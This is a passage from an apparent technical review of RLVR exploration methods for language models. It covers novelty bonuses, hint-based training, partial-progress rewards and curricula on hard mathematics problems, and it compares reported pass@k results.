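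Most of this evidence concerns mathematics and programming, as *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out. The findings may differ for tasks in which a model takes many actions and reacts to their results. These tasks often require long chains of steps, so they may offer more room for new combinations, but the *KARL* result is too limited to show this.

### What solved open problems can show

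In autumn 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results go well beyond any benchmark discussed above. Nobody had published a solution, so the systems can't have reproduced one from memory. Where a proof checker has accepted every step, the final answer can't be a lucky guess either, which removes the main objection to pass@k in mathematics.

The results show what a complete system can do, but not which part of its development was responsible. Between pretraining and the final proof, a developer may add supervised training, several kinds of reinforcement learning, tools, and a search over many attempts. The system could have solved a problem because RLVR produced a new method, or because RLVR made familiar steps reliable enough to complete a very long argument, as in the 20-step example.

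To separate these contributions, a laboratory would have to run the original model from just before RLVR on the same problems, with the same tools, prompts and number of attempts. A newer model may have seen the published proofs. The laboratory would also have to report the problems the final system failed to solve.

If the final system solved an open problem on one attempt in ten, and the earlier model failed 1,000 attempts under the same conditions, the earlier model's success rate would probably be below 0.3%. RLVR would then have raised the rate by a factor of at least 33, which in practice would be a new ability. To judge whether the method was also new, we would need to examine the proofs and check whether the earlier model used the same ideas on easier problems.

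## What helps training find solutions the base model almost never produces?

Problems that the model fails on every attempt give GRPO no direct signal, and training on other problems makes only some of them solvable. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts before training. During 1,200 steps of GRPO, average pass@8 on these problems rose to about 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps and then stopped rising. At the end, more than three quarters of the problems were still unsolved. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that such problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable.

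Researchers have tried to help models find these rare solutions faster by rewarding novelty, starting attempts partway through a solution, rewarding partial progress, and changing the order or form of the problems. Some of these methods rely on the model's own search, while others use information from a person or a stronger model. If a model improves after training with a teacher's solutions, the gain doesn't show that trial and error alone can extend its abilities.

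### Rewarding answers the model has rarely given

UCB1's bonus depends on how often the player has tried each arm, but a model hardly ever repeats an exact response. Song and colleagues count final answers instead, since their base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even with many samples. The bonus for giving answer a to problem x is

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

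where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer during training. The bonus is 1 for a new answer, 0.5 after four uses and 0.1 after 100. Song and colleagues add it to the rollout's advantage with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. They leave the tokens of the final answer out of this update, so that the model can't earn the bonus just by writing a different number after the same reasoning.

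With this bonus, the model solved more training problems, but its test scores did not improve consistently. One check can show that an answer is wrong, yet the model still earns a bonus of 0.32 the tenth time it gives that answer. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeated wrong answers hurt performance on new problems.

Their improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers used fewer than four times and negative for those used more than four times. With a constant of 1, which they used on the easier dataset, the bonus is never positive, so it only penalizes repetition. They also switch the bonus off when every rollout in a group is correct, because it would otherwise discourage the right answer.

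A second method ignores past steps and penalizes repetition within the current group of n rollouts:

$$b_i=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j].$$

If eight rollouts give the answer 12 five times, 7 twice and 30 once, the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0. A model could avoid this penalty by giving the same eight different answers at every step, so the method does less to widen the search during training and is better suited to producing a final policy with varied answers.

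The table gives test scores averaged over two models and two training sets. The last two columns use the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each run.

| Method | Final pass@1 | Final pass@32 | Best pass@1 | Best pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.8% | 48.3% | 30.9% | 55.0% |
| Count bonus | 30.1% | 49.4% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 32.0% | 49.4% | 32.5% | 55.0% |
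| Penalty for repeats in the group | 31.5% | 51.0% | 31.8% | 54.9% |

At the end of training, the penalty for repeats had raised pass@32 by almost three points, but all four methods had nearly the same pass@32 at their best checkpoints. The bonuses therefore seem to have limited the loss of solutions late in training without raising the peak, and stopping GRPO early would have preserved pass@32 at least as well.

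A bandit model in the same paper helps explain why novelty is of limited help on hard problems. Ruling out wrong answers narrows the search but doesn't indicate which of the remaining paths is correct. Suppose a fraction p of all reasoning paths lead to the correct answer, and the learner can rule out a fraction ρ of all paths once it has seen the wrong answers they produce. Finding the correct answer then takes roughly (1 − ρ)/p further attempts. If one path in 1,000 is correct and the learner can rule out half of them, the search takes about 500 attempts instead of 1,000. Getting down to 10 attempts would require ruling out 99% of paths.

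Song and colleagues also trained a Llama model on 996 problems it had failed in all 512 attempts. The bonuses helped it solve more of these during training than GRPO did, but no method meaningfully improved its results on the test problems. Lucky guesses may partly explain the training gains, because a policy that varies its answers will hit the right number more often.

### Rewarding unfamiliar reasoning

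Counting answers treats two different solutions as repetition if they end in the same number. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. They average the last layer's hidden states over a response and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. During training, the reward for response i becomes

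$$r_i+\beta\,h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{G}h_jh_j^{\top},$$

where β sets the strength of the bonus and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix Σ records which directions the group's vectors already cover. In a two-dimensional example with λ = 1, suppose seven responses have the vector (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). The seven similar responses each get a bonus of 1/8, and the unusual one gets 1/2. This difference provides a signal even if all eight responses are wrong.

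Unlike the count bonus, this bonus doesn't depend on earlier groups, because Σ is reset for each one. A response counts as new if it differs from the others in its group, even if the model wrote something similar at the previous step.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus. On the 2024 AIME, the resulting model did as well with 80 attempts per problem as the GRPO-trained model did with 256. With many attempts, it also matched or beat the base model, while the GRPO-trained model did worse than the base model. Its responses to MATH problems were less likely under the base model than the base model's own responses, whereas the GRPO-trained model's were more likely. Tuyls and colleagues take the lower likelihood as evidence of new behavior. It is suggestive, but unusual wording could also explain it.

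How well the bonus works depends on the quality of the representations used to compute it. A separate test, without training, used the same measure to select a varied subset from a pool of responses. Strong models nearly always benefited, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed on responses sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent text looks new without being any more likely to be correct.

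### Problems with no success in 128 attempts

*POPE* tested several kinds of exploration on mathematics problems chosen because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts at each one. Each attempt could use up to 32,000 tokens, to avoid mistaking a cut-off response for a lack of ability. In later measurements, the model solved these problems in 0.57% of attempts. If every problem had this success rate, the chance of failing 128 times in a row would be 48%, so the model could probably solve many of them, but only rarely.

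Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO made hardly any more of these problems solvable, and the model's output became increasingly random. Raising GRPO's upper clipping limit had a similar effect. The paper's explanation is that one update is too small to make a rare correct solution likely. The update mostly strengthens words such as "Wait", which can lead in many directions, and weakens the model's usual choices without replacing them with the solution.

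Training directly for pass@k also failed. This objective gives wrong rollouts partial credit when others in the group succeed. With eight rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 4, each wrong rollout gets 43% as much credit as the correct one. The partial credit preserves variety on problems the model can already solve, but it weakens the signal from a rare success. If all eight rollouts fail, they all get zero credit and the model still learns nothing.

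Adding easier problems made the results worse. The first column of results below gives pass@1 and then pass@16 on the hard problems after ordinary training. Before training, these rates were 0.6% and 7.4%.

| Training problems | Ordinary training | With partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% / 23.8% | 14.3% / 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |

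The paper attributes the decline to interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards and holds back progress on the others. Part of the decline may simply come from the model getting fewer attempts at hard problems, which make up only a fifth of the mix when it includes 1,000 easy ones. But in an experiment with just two problems, an unrelated easy problem also slowed learning on the hard one. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, easy examples were essential, probably because they used the same rules as the hard ones.

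### Starting from part of a solution

The last column of the table shows *POPE*'s method. For each hard problem, it takes a solution written by a person or another model and finds the shortest opening section from which the base model succeeds at least once. If no section works, it picks a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts contain only the hard problem, and the other half add the opening section with an instruction to continue from it. The model writes the rest, and training never rewards it for reproducing the opening section.

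Hints can greatly raise the chance of a first success. On the 147 problems in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, pass@8 before training was 2.2% without a hint and rose to 34.0%, 53.6%, 72.3% and 85.4% as the model saw more of a teacher's solution. But a long hint can leave the model so little work that it succeeds without the skill the problem was meant to teach, which is why *POPE* uses the shortest hint that works.

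Most of the gain in pass@1 on the hard problems came from ordinary training on those problems alone, which raised it from 0.6% to 13.6%. Hints added less than two points to pass@1 but nearly ten to pass@16. Training with hints also helped on new problems, which the model attempted without them. After training on hard problems only, pass@1 on the 2025 HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, was 31.0% without hints in training and 37.8% with them.

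Supervised training on the same full solutions was much less effective. It left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0% and lowered pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from 48.1% to 33.9%. The paper suggests that human solutions are so unlike the model's own reasoning that imitating them disrupts it.

### How a skill learned with a hint carries over

A hint starts the model at a point from which it can sometimes finish the solution. Practicing from there makes it more reliable at finishing, including when it reaches a similar point without a hint.

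Suppose the model reaches a useful intermediate step in 1% of attempts and can finish from there 2% of the time. Its success rate without a hint is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If practice with hints raises the chance of finishing to 50%, the success rate without a hint rises to 0.005, 25 times higher. A group of eight rollouts then has a 4% chance of containing at least one success, up from 0.16%. Training without hints can then start to reinforce the opening moves that the hints used to supply.

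Training with hints improves attempts without them only if both kinds of attempt pass through similar points. *POPE* argues that reasoning models make this more likely because they often recheck earlier steps, including those in the hint. To test this, the paper instructed the model to continue without repeating or mentioning any part of the hint. The model became better at solving problems with hints, but its pass@32 without hints was lower than under the original instruction. The result supports the explanation, although the new instruction also changed the model's writing in other ways.

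A model trained with hints may score higher without having learned the hints' content. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tested for such learning on 87 physics problems that the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts and that were not in the training data. Ordinary training raised the score from 0.16 to 0.26, almost entirely because the model finished 69% of its responses, up from 39%. Its accuracy on finished responses stayed at 38%. A model trained with hints about how to set up the problem scored only 0.009 and 0.019 higher than two ordinary runs, differences the experiment could not distinguish from zero. Most of the problems originally came with figures, which made the test difficult for text-only training, and the paper concludes that the results neither show nor rule out learning from the hints' content.

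### Suggesting a method without solving the problem

A hint can be as short as the name of a theorem. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model suggest two theorems or techniques for each problem, without checking whether they were useful. On average, half of the rollouts received one of the suggestions at random, and the rest saw only the problem. If a model uses a technique in one attempt out of 1,000, but in one out of five when the prompt names it, then naming it reduces the average number of attempts needed to see it used from 1,000 to five.

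*POPE* relies on the model to carry a skill over to prompts without hints, but this method trains for it directly, by adding the term

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[A\,\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The model writes response y after seeing problem x and suggestion c. Minimizing the loss L makes responses with a positive advantage A more likely when the model sees only the problem.

With eight rollouts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached an average pass@1 of 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO reached 45.4% with eight rollouts, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. Random suggestions from the outside model worked better than those ranked as most helpful, so variety seems to matter more than finding the best suggestion. They also worked better than suggestions the model made for itself, so it is unclear how much the outside model's knowledge contributed.

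### Rewarding partial progress

A reference solution can serve as a marking guide instead of a hint. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used a second copy of the base model as a judge. The judge saw the reference solution, while the model being trained saw only the problem. The judge compared each response with the solution and gave it a score from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Even when every final answer in a group is wrong, the response that made the most progress can still get the highest reward.

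In the simpler version, the whole response gets one score. In the other, the judge scores the response after each section, and each later section gets the change in score, $A_t=s_t-s_{t-1}$. The first section gets $s_1-s_T$, where $s_T$ is the final score, so the values always add up to zero. If the scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the three sections get −0.5, +0.25 and +0.25. When a response improves steadily, its first section therefore gets a negative value, and training makes that opening less likely. This seems poorly suited to encouraging good first steps, and the single score did slightly better on average.

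Xiang and colleagues trained on problems that the base model failed in all 64 attempts, then continued with ordinary RLVR on the same family of problems. The table shows pass@1 averaged over four sets of competition problems.

| First stage of training | After both stages |
|---|---|
| None (base model, no second stage) | 42.5% |
| Copying reference solutions | 24.7% |
| GRPO with 0/1 rewards | 48.2% |
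| One partial-progress score per response | 51.9% |
| A score after each section | 51.3% |

The method improved on GRPO by three to four points. After the first stage alone, average pass@16 was 71.0% with a single partial-progress score, 69.0% with GRPO and 68.4% for the base model. The method therefore gave the second stage a somewhat better start, but pass@16 doesn't measure whether it produced solutions that the base model would almost never find.

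In mathematics, the useful information came mostly from the reference solution. Xiang and colleagues averaged the rates at which the judge gave wrong answers a high score and correct answers a low one. With the right solution, the average error rate was 17.8%. It rose to 39.2% without a solution and to 50.4%, no better than guessing, with a solution to a different problem. On programming problems, the error rate was only 8.2% even without a reference. But in a separate experiment with a larger model, ordinary GRPO reached 55.0% on a programming benchmark, compared with 41.9% for partial-progress scores. Running the code already gives accurate feedback, and a half-written program may not run at all.

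This resembles Clay and colleagues' dense reward for an AIME problem, which also depended on a known solution. The model generates every response itself, but the reference solution determines which failures count as progress. A five-level score can provide up to 2.3 bits of information per response, whereas a verifier's verdict provides none when failure is certain.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* also gives failed attempts different advantages, based on their rank within the group. It reports earlier first successes and higher pass@k. Such a ranking helps only if higher-ranked attempts are closer to a solution.

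### Teaching at the edge of what the model can solve

A curriculum can use a teacher's help only where the model needs it most. In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a curriculum with three rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, in three separate runs. Problems that take more than 32 attempts on average are "frontier" problems, and those that remain unsolved are "beyond".
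2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 frontier and beyond problems, and the model learns to copy them.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones while keeping enough that it can sometimes solve.

The table averages results for five models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH-500.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 49.0% |
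| Ordinary RLVR | 12.8% | 48.5% |
| Curriculum | 17.5% | 58.8% |

Across the five models, Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which the untrained model failed a problem on all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. Unsolved cases fell to 350 in total, which means that 38 previously solved cases became unsolved. By contrast, in the comparisons by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, ordinary RLVR lost more problems than it gained.

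These gains are hard to interpret, partly because the untrained models' scores are surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts, although Xiang and colleagues measured 19.4% with a single attempt. If the test settings cut responses short or suited the untrained models badly, much of the improvement could come from learning to finish or format an answer. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it counts 86 problems that the untrained model never solved, but its benchmark scores imply 53. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 after the curriculum, the main results give 63.9% with one attempt, but the appendix gives 46.1% with one attempt and 63.9% with two.

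Even if the gains are real, the experiment doesn't show where they came from, because it has no run with only the teacher's solutions and no run with the same problem selection but no teacher. A few dozen examples are very little supervised data, but each is a complete solution to a problem near or beyond the model's limit.

### Making the problems easier

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems as simpler versions that the model can sometimes solve. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with the 1% to 4% the paper cites for earlier methods. The comparison is rough because those methods used different models and problems.

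Rewriting a problem can also supply information. An AIME answer can be any of 1,000 whole numbers, so turning the problem into a multiple-choice question with four options rules out 996 of them. This gives the model about 8 bits of information, and writing the options requires knowing the correct answer. Guessing then succeeds a quarter of the time, so most groups become active, but a success is weaker evidence of sound reasoning. In *RLVE*, by contrast, a program generated easier problems and checked the answers, so nobody had to supply a solution to the hard ones.

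*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses verified solutions to identify skills a model lacks. It gave a model 98 mathematics problems the model had never solved, each with a simpler subproblem requiring one of the skills in the solution. The model then solved 78 of the problems at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%. This result shows what the model can do with the subproblem in its prompt, not what it would retain after training.

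### Outside information and extra computation

The methods differ greatly in what they need beyond a verifier.

| Method | Outside information | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for rare answers | None | Storing and comparing answers |
| Bonus from hidden states | None | Comparing 512-number vectors within each group |
| Suggested techniques | Names of theorems or methods | About 44% more training computation for the same number of rollouts |
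| Partial solutions | A solution to each hard problem | Finding hard problems and testing hints |
| Partial-progress scores | A solution to each problem | At least one judgment per rollout |
| Curriculum near the model's limit | 20 to 43 solutions per round | Up to 768 attempts per problem in each round |
| Easier versions | Depends on how they are made | Writing and checking the new problems |

The two novelty bonuses add little computation to training because they use rollouts that GRPO would generate anyway. Tuyls and colleagues' selection test picks varied responses from a large pool, which reduces the number of checks but not the number of responses generated. In an experiment with protein sequences, their method needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random selection, but it first had to generate all 2,048 candidates for each prompt. Needing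 fewer checks would be valuable if each one required laboratory work, though this experiment used computer predictions.

Finding the hardest problems itself takes a lot of compute. Confirming that 256 problems have no success in 128 attempts takes 32,768 long responses, plus the responses to problems that turn out to be easier. Cai and colleagues' three runs of 256 attempts on 1,948 problems come to about 1.5 million responses per round. Stopping at the first success would have reduced this to about 117,000 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. For partial-progress scores, the first stage used 82,800 rollouts, and the judge had to read each one at least once.

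Lee and colleagues give the clearest comparison of total computation. Training with their suggestions took more computation than GRPO with eight rollouts, but matched GRPO with 32 rollouts using about a fifth of the tokens and a third of the training computation. Methods that use complete solutions also require human work if a person has to write the solutions.

An unsolved problem has no known solution to use as a hint or marking guide. A developer can still train with hints on solved problems and test whether the skill carries over, as it appeared to on HMMT. The model would then attempt the unsolved problem without hints, but its training would still have used information it did not find by itself.
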